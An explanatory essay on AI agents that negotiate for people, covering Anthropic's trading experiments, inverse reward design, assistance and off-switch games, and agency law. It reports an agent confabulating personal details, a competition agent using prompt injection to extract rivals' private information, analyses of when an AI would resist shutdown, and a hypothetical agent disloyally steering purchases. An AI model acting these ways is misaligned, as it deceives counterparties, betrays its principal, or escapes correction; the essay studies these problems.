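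A participant named Rowan wanted an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent sighed and tipped its hat throughout its negotiations. A language model can easily follow an instruction about style, and the owner can quickly see whether it did. But the instruction didn't specify what information the agent should keep private. When the agent advertised for a bicycle, it revealed its budget by writing that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket".

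Sellers already knew that this agent had $100, because every participant did, but now they also knew it might spend all of it on a bike. An Opus agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, the cowboy offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In another run, with Haiku selling, Rowan's agent bought the same bike from the same owner for $38. We can't tell from one pair of sales whether the announcement raised the price Rowan paid, because the seller's model also differed.

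Another participant, Mark, said it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", because he would be dealing with his coworkers. He also hoped to help people take up new hobbies. If his agent sold a colleague something for $3 less, it may have done exactly what he wanted, but the $3 counts as a loss in the price comparison. Anthropic measured prices, deals and satisfaction, but not what Mark's colleagues thought of him afterward.

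One employee offered a free day with her dog, so there was no price to maximise. Two agents negotiated an agreement, which the people then carried out with the dog. During the negotiation, one agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new home with a remarkable chair. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online and not fully acting as somebody's agent. Claude had little real information about the person it represented. Anyone lending or borrowing a dog would want accurate information about the other household.

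By contrast, one instruction in the market could probably not have gone badly. Mikaela told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. She had capped the price and had no preference about what it bought.

### A book swap with a built-in test

Project Deal had no direct measure of how much an agent learned from its interview, but its sequel did. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and bargained with each other on a trading floor. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology site Clubic, puts the number of participants at 201.

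Each participant also ranked ten books, and their agent tried to guess the ranking from the chat. Anthropic used the participant's ranking to check the agent's. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, says employees gave their agents the ranked lists before trading began. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description, because an agent that had the list would not have needed to guess the ranking.

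The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. For each pair, such as a thriller and a history of Rome, the agent either puts the participant's preferred book first or doesn't. At 61% it gets about 27 pairs right and 18 wrong, whereas a random order would get 22 or 23 right on average. A standard way to express this is Kendall's rank correlation:

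*rank correlation = share of pairs right − share of pairs wrong = 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22*

Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones average 0, and opposite ones score −1.

For any one reader, a score of 0.22 could be luck, since about a quarter of all random orders would get at least 27 pairs right. An average of 61% across some two hundred people is far too high to be luck, but the chat may not explain all of it. An agent that had never spoken to a reader could beat a random order by putting widely liked books first, just as the agent in the lottery experiment predicted 65% of choices without knowing anything about the person.

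On the other hand, 100% would be an unfair target. Most people know which of ten books they want most and which they would never open, but might order the middle six differently next week. Some of the 18 wrong pairs are probably books the reader likes almost equally.

### Losses in the interview and losses in trading

Anthropic concludes that its market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and less because of how the agents traded. The 61% figure allows a rough check of that claim.

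The table shows the average value to a reader of the book she takes home, where her favourite of the ten books is worth 10 points, the next one 9, and so on down to 1. The calculation assumes that her tastes and the agent's errors both follow a bell curve, and that the errors are just large enough to produce 61% agreement.

| What the agent knows | What it gets in trading | Average value to the reader |
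|---|---|---|
| Her exact ranking | Its first choice | 10 |
| A ranking that matches hers on 61% of pairs | Its first choice | about 7.0 |
| The same ranking | Its third choice | about 6.1 |
| Nothing | A random book | 5.5 |

She loses 3 points to gaps in the agent's knowledge, even when it trades perfectly. If it has to settle for its third choice, she loses another 0.9. If it trades no better than picking a book at random, she loses another 1.5 instead, half as much as she loses to the knowledge gaps. Under the same assumptions, an interview that raised the agreement to 75% would make the agent's first choice worth about 8.5. This supports Anthropic's claim.

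The check leaves out two things. First, several people may want the same novel, but only one can have it. Even agents that knew everyone's tastes would then average less than 10 points, so the interview does not account for the whole 3-point gap. Second, getting no book lowers a reader's score much more than a poor trade does. If one agent in five got no book, that alone would reduce the average by about 1.4 points. The claim is therefore safest if nearly every reader got a book.

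### Model strength against instructions

Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Half of the agents had orders to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to make sure that everyone left with a book. Clubic reports that the ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than the considerate ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku.

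This is better evidence about the effect of instructions than Project Deal provides. Anthropic assigned the instructions, so a difference between ruthless and considerate agents can't be explained by the kind of person who asks for a ruthless one.

However, Clubic explains that these scores use the ranking Claude produced from the chat. They measure how well an agent pursued what it took its principal to want. On the bell-curve assumptions above, moving up a place on Claude's list is worth about a third of a place on the reader's own, so the 0.12 would shrink to about 0.04. The main results from the two markets rest on quite different judgements:

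| Result | Whose judgement it uses |
|---|---|
| Deal: Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45 | Nobody's, only prices |
| Deal: fairness of 4.05 and 4.06, and 17 of 28 ranking the Opus run higher | The participants' |
| Swap: agreement on 61% of pairs | Claude's ranking compared with the participant's |
| Swap: 0.02 for ruthless orders, 0.12 for Opus | Claude's ranking |

Clubic advises that users gain more by choosing a powerful model than by polishing their instructions. This holds for instructions about an agent's manner, such as telling it to be tough, but the experiments compared no other kind. The agents learned about their principals, such as which novels a reader loves, from the interviews, and the rough calculation above suggests that better knowledge of this kind would be worth a great deal. A user with half an hour to spare should probably spend it telling her agent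 about herself rather than how to behave.

Imas, Lee and Misra found that results depended heavily on who had written an agent's prompt, which Anthropic acknowledges is in tension with Project Deal's results. Project Deal's interviews may explain why the findings differ. Imas, Lee and Misra's participants wrote their prompts unaided, whereas Project Deal's interviewer asked everyone about the same subjects. That probably evened out much of the difference between people who are good at briefing an agent and people who aren't.

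If the model matters this much, it also matters who can afford a good one. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans, and Meta charges people who use its Muse agent beyond a free allowance. Michelle Vaccaro, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies negotiation between agents, sees a benefit for people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. But she warns that if wealthier people get the best agents first, existing gaps in bargaining power could widen.

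### One's own book or a book for everyone

Clubic reports that the considerate agents in Project Swap accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. According to 凤凰网, some of the considerate agents did this so that every agent could get a book.

Anthropic wanted everyone to leave the swap with a book they would enjoy, but that goal doesn't determine how far down her own list a reader should go so that a colleague gets something. One reader might happily take her third choice, while another might have joined for one particular novel. Whether the agents served their principals depends on this preference, which a conversation about reading would not reveal. The agents followed whichever rule Anthropic had given them.

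On the point scale, an agent that takes its third choice instead of its first gives up 2 points on its own ranking but only about 0.9 on the reader's, because its ranking is an uncertain guess at her tastes. Suppose the sacrifice gets a random book, worth 5.5 points on average, to a colleague who would otherwise have had none. The reader should approve if she cares about the colleague's gain at least 16% as much as her own. An agent that treated its own ranking as exact would put the threshold at 36%, and might refuse a sacrifice that she would gladly have made.

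Sixteen percent is a low bar among people who share an office, but it may be too high for strangers on a resale site, where a seller might want only the best price. So a default that suits one market can be wrong in another, even for the same person.

Project Deal's interviews also left questions out. They covered what people would pay for the things they wanted, but not how people would choose between those things, or between buying them and keeping the money. Someone who would pay $65 for a folding bike on Monday may not want it on Thursday, after her agent has spent $80 on other things.

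Anthropic may end up setting the defaults for such tradeoffs. The company has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while still reaching a fair result, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Clubic and 凤凰网. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. It has also reportedly considered having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. Clubic compares this to a mandate in French law, under which a representative may act only within the powers the client has granted. By that standard, a considerate agent would need its reader's permission before taking the third-choice book.

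### Colleagues, small sums and one company's models

All the participants in both markets worked for Anthropic, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. They probably knew more about Claude than most people do and liked it more. They would also see each other again at work, which gave them a reason to be generous that online buyers and sellers don't have. The sums were small and Anthropic supplied the money, so buying a duplicate snowboard was an amusing mistake. The same purchase might have upset someone who had spent their rent money on it.

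Anthropic was also testing its own product. To its credit, it published the finding that people with its weaker model got worse deals, although that finding also gives customers a reason to buy the stronger one. In both experiments, Claude interviewed the participants and traded for them. It also decided which participants in Project Deal had asked for aggression, and produced the ranking behind the trading scores in Project Swap. If Claude tends to misread people in a particular way, the same error could enter at several of these points unnoticed.

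Anthropic says that it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. Vaccaro's research suggests what a harsher market might be like. She analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over matters such as job contracts and leases. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal private information.

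This complicates the case for longer interviews. An agent that knows more about its principal can find her a better book among colleagues, but among strangers it also has more information it could give away, such as that she would pay $90 for a bike and needs it by Monday.

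## When an agent should go back and ask

An agent needs a shorter interview if it can go back to its principal when something unexpected comes up, which the agents in Project Deal could not do. But Ana asked an agent to handle her Saturday to save herself trouble, and checking every detail with her would defeat that purpose. The agent needs a way to tell which gaps in its instructions are worth asking her about.

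### The brief as evidence

If Ana's agent treats her brief as the whole objective, and the brief doesn't mention noise, the agent will give noise no weight. It could instead treat the brief as evidence of what she wants, written by a fallible person with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots whose designers write a reward function.

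In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has in mind only maps with dirt, grass and targets, so it never occurs to her to penalise lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into lava. Under inverse reward design, it does the following:

1. It starts from the reward Alice wrote and the maps she had in mind when she wrote it.
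2. It considers many rewards she might really have wanted, some of which penalise lava.
3. For each of these, it works out how well the written reward would have served her on the original maps.
4. It gives more probability to the candidates that the written reward would have served well.
5. On a new map, it judges each step of a route by the least favourable of the candidates that are still plausible.

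The third and fourth steps rest on one assumption:

*P(written reward, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the original maps)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. Alice's maps had no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot can't tell which she wanted, so it drives around the lava.

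In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, robots using this method entered it less often than literal ones. The method helped even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted the terrain into the familiar categories. The literal robot did worse because the software could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to make a harder inference, from behaviour planned on terrain that was already sorted.

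The same reasoning applies to Ana. Suppose a quarter of people in her position would hate a noisy evening. If she wrote her brief with restaurants and walks in mind, she had no reason to mention noise, so the chance that she hates it is still 25%. But suppose she wrote it while looking at a list of nightclubs. If people who hate noise would forget to mention it only 5% of the time, and everyone else would never mention it, then

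*chance that she hates noise = (0.25 × 0.05) ÷ (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75) ≈ 0.016*

An omission is therefore good evidence only if the principal had a reason to think about the subject.

The method requires the agent to know which situations the writer had in mind and to have a candidate reward close to the true one. The model also treats mistakes as random, although people may tend to forget the same kinds of things. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, but this still assumes that she has one, and Ana may have no settled view on nightclubs.

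Caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't recognise will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Ana's agent, likewise, would never suggest a new kind of evening. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem.

### Learning while the task goes on

In inverse reward design, the person writes one reward and has no further part. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a longer exchange, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot play it together under these rules:

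- Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants.
- The human knows what she wants. The robot does not, but both know how likely each possibility was at the start.
- At every step, both see the situation, act, and observe what the other did.

The robot updates its beliefs from the human's actions. Because the two share a reward, the robot benefits from learning and the human benefits from teaching, so designers don't have to add learning or teaching as separate goals.

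In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. A choice she makes to teach the robot can therefore be better evidence of her preferences than the one she would have made alone.

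Early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. The assumptions have changed less. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective, and both players still know the starting probabilities. But Ana doesn't know what her agent believed about her before it read the brief, so she can't tell which hints it needs.

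When an agent serves several people, they may also mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which people first demonstrate their tastes by making choices, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. If one agent planned for both friends this way, Ben could exaggerate his love of clubs only by choosing evenings he enjoyed less, which would reduce his incentive to mislead the agent but might not remove it.

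### When a question is worth the interruption

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) simplifies the agent's decision to a robot's choice between acting, switching itself off, and letting a human decide. If the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, and she is at least somewhat rational, it has a positive incentive to leave the decision to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the payoffs so that acting yields an amount that the human knows and the robot doesn't, and switching off yields zero.

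That game doesn't charge for the human's time. With a charge, the rule for interrupting becomes

*ask if the chance of being wrong × the loss if wrong > the cost of asking*

The drawbacks of asking include the demand on Ana's attention and the risk that an offer lapses while the agent waits. Suppose her agent can accept a deal for Saturday night that is worth 10 to her if it is welcome and -40 if it isn't. The chance that it is unwelcome is 0.25, and asking subtracts 1 from the value she gets.

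| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 | −2.5 |
| Declines | | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.75 × 10 − 1 | 6.5 |

Asking takes away 1 point but avoids an expected loss of 10, so it beats accepting by 9 points. It must also beat declining, and it wouldn't if the deal were almost certainly unwelcome. With these payoffs, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the deal is unwelcome is between 2.5% and 90%.

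The table assumes that Ana always gives the right answer. If she were wrong 10% of the time, asking would be worth 4.75. If she were wrong more than about 37% of the time, the agent would do better to decline without asking. Her accuracy depends partly on how the agent words the question. She might say yes to "Shall I confirm Saturday?" without thinking, but "The club will be loud and the deposit is nonrefundable. Shall I book it?" gives her the two facts she needs.

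### An agent that is sure and wrong

The agent can only use its own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. In this table the true chance is always 25%.

| Agent's estimate | Value it expects from accepting | Value it expects from asking | Decision | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.5 | 6.5 | Asks | 6.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | Asks | 6.5 |
| 1.6% | 9.2 | 8.8 | Accepts | −2.5 |

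A moderate underestimate of the risk does no harm here, because a question is a much smaller burden than a bad evening. But the agent calculated the 1.6% by assuming that Ana wrote her brief with nightclubs in mind. If she was thinking of restaurants, the agent's arithmetic is correct but its assumption about her is wrong, and it has no reason to hesitate. The margin for error also shrinks as the penalty for asking grows. If that penalty were 5, an agent that put the risk at just under half its true level would go ahead without asking.

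Carey (2017) objects to the whole approach in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A system that is learning what people value has a reason to obey a shutdown command if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable, but Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes that reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model, when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. That uncertainty still doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

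Carey argues for systems that obey even if their model of the person's values is wrong, relying instead on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works. Ana's payment software could block any nonrefundable deposit above $50 until she approves it, however confident the agent is. The limit will sometimes interrupt her needlessly, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of what she wants.

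The rule also can't prompt a question about something the agent has never considered. In the negotiation with Ben's agent, Ana's agent had no estimate for noise. Inverse reward design suggests, as a partial remedy, that the agent check with the principal when a situation differs from those the brief was written for. Ana's agent would then ask about the first plan with a dance floor, even if it couldn't say what might be wrong with the plan.

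### Advisors, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely people want to be involved and whether their involvement helps. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, and each player had their own private values for the chips. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

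Each group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not veto the move. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose not to use the AI on any turn.

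Afterward, the players chose the kind of help they would want in another game. The last column compares each group's gains with those of groups that had no AI, on a scale where 1 is the most a group could have achieved.

| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

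People therefore preferred the advisor, even though groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI, from an earlier study, averaged 0.537. The researchers call the delegate's effect significant in the paper's abstract, but it misses the usual threshold once they correct for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers the advisor drafted, more often making them smaller than larger. Only about 30% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. But this explanation doesn't fit all the data. Accepted offers made with AI help created nearly the same joint gain with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The larger gap was between offers people made by hand, which created 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Good offers from the delegates may have improved the trading for everyone,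 or the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. The researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate these two explanations.

The experiment's design also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took almost 11 seconds to respond, which left less time to consider advice. The researchers had fixed the value of every chip, so players had no unstated preferences for a question to uncover. The result is relevant to a shop owner whose agent haggles over the price of crisps, but it is little help in deciding whether Ana's agent should choose her evening without asking.

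As a compromise, *Choose Your Agent* proposes a veto window, in which the agent announces a move and carries it out unless the user objects in time. The agent should take silence as consent only where accepting without the user's answer is better than declining. In the worked example, if Ana doesn't see the message, the deal is worth −2.5 to her when silence means yes and 0 when it means no. If her loss from an unwelcome evening were only 5, the deal would be worth 6.25 when silence means yes.

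### What agency law adds

Courts have long had to judge whether a human agent should have gone ahead. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) explain the American doctrine of implied authority, under which an agent may do what it reasonably believes the principal has consented to. Suppose a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., then picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do so, because the document was urgent and the manager gave no further instructions. If the manager had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50.

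This test addresses part of Carey's objection, because the agent's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. An assistant who sincerely believes that the manager would approve still lacks authority if no reasonable person in the same position would believe it. By that standard, an estimate of 1.6% would not excuse Ana's agent if any sensible person would have wondered about the noise. Principals are also legally bound by the discretion they grant, so someone who says "arrange something fun" may have to accept a reasonable plan that she regrets.

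The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit wherever the instructions leave a choice open. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover this case. Asking the user doesn't help much either, since a disloyal agent also decides which options to ask about.

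Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. If the agent discloses whom it represents and has the authority to make a deal, the contract binds the principal. If the agent hides the principal, the other party can hold the agent responsible. When a principal gives an agent a title and official purchase orders, a seller can rely on that apparent authority even if the agent has exceeded its private instructions. An agent who had no authority may owe the seller for any resulting loss.

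The worked example counted only Ana's gains and losses, so it left these people out. Her agent could save her a question by booking three restaurants and cancelling two on the night, but the cancellations would hurt the restaurants. Riedl and Desai describe a related harm from bots that reserve tables to resell them, which can leave a restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge.

Human agents obey these rules partly because they can be sued, and software can't be. Desai and Riedl therefore treat the law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. The interfaces agents use to buy things already check identity and ability to pay, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken purchase. These safeguards protect money better than they protect other things, such as the gym booking that an agent cancelled for a stranger, which no bank could have restored.

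### Negotiation norms and signed mandates

In October 2026, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported on Anthropic's talks with law firms about how agents should negotiate, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the article, says Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The open questions include how often an agent should ask humans for guidance, and how it should judge other agents' reliability without growing ever more suspicious.

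The digitally signed mandates that Anthropic has reportedly considered would mainly help the other side in a negotiation. Ben's agent could check that Ana's agent had permission to commit her to an evening out. But the mandate would need to prove this without revealing the most she would pay, or every seller would ask for that amount.

Signing a brief doesn't make it more complete. Ana could sign a mandate that doesn't mention noise, and might then find it harder to object. A suggestion reported in Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same news, would do more to solve her problem. Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with advisers, who must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The book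 rankings in Project Swap were a simple test of that kind.

### The price of asking too often

Suppose planning a Saturday involves 30 small decisions, each with a 2% chance of a mistake that would lose Ana 5 points. If each question uses up 1 point, asking about all of them uses up 30 points to avoid an expected loss of only 3. One question about the deal for Saturday night avoids a loss of 10. An agent can therefore prevent most of the loss by asking a few questions about decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, and using its own judgement for the rest.

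Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how many came before it. A tenth message in one afternoon is more annoying than the first, and a user who has approved nine harmless bookings may approve the tenth without reading it, so the question interrupts her but gives her little protection. Veto windows have the same weakness, since a user who feels she must check every announcement is again doing work she had given to the agent.

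An agent can get more from each question by asking about a rule instead of a single case. Suppose a shop's agent handles 200 small refund requests a month, and deciding each one without guidance has an expected loss of 0.1 points. If interrupting the owner with a question counts as a loss of 1 point, no single request justifies asking. But the owner could answer "May I refund anything under $20?" once, which would avoid up to 20 points of loss a month. A question asked before a task begins can likewise guide many later decisions.

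People also differ in how much they mind being asked. In *Choose Your Agent*, one player who liked the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision", while another valued the advisor because it left them in "full control". If Ana enjoys choosing where to go with her friends, she may like being asked, and her agent should offer her the choice even when it already knows what she will pick.
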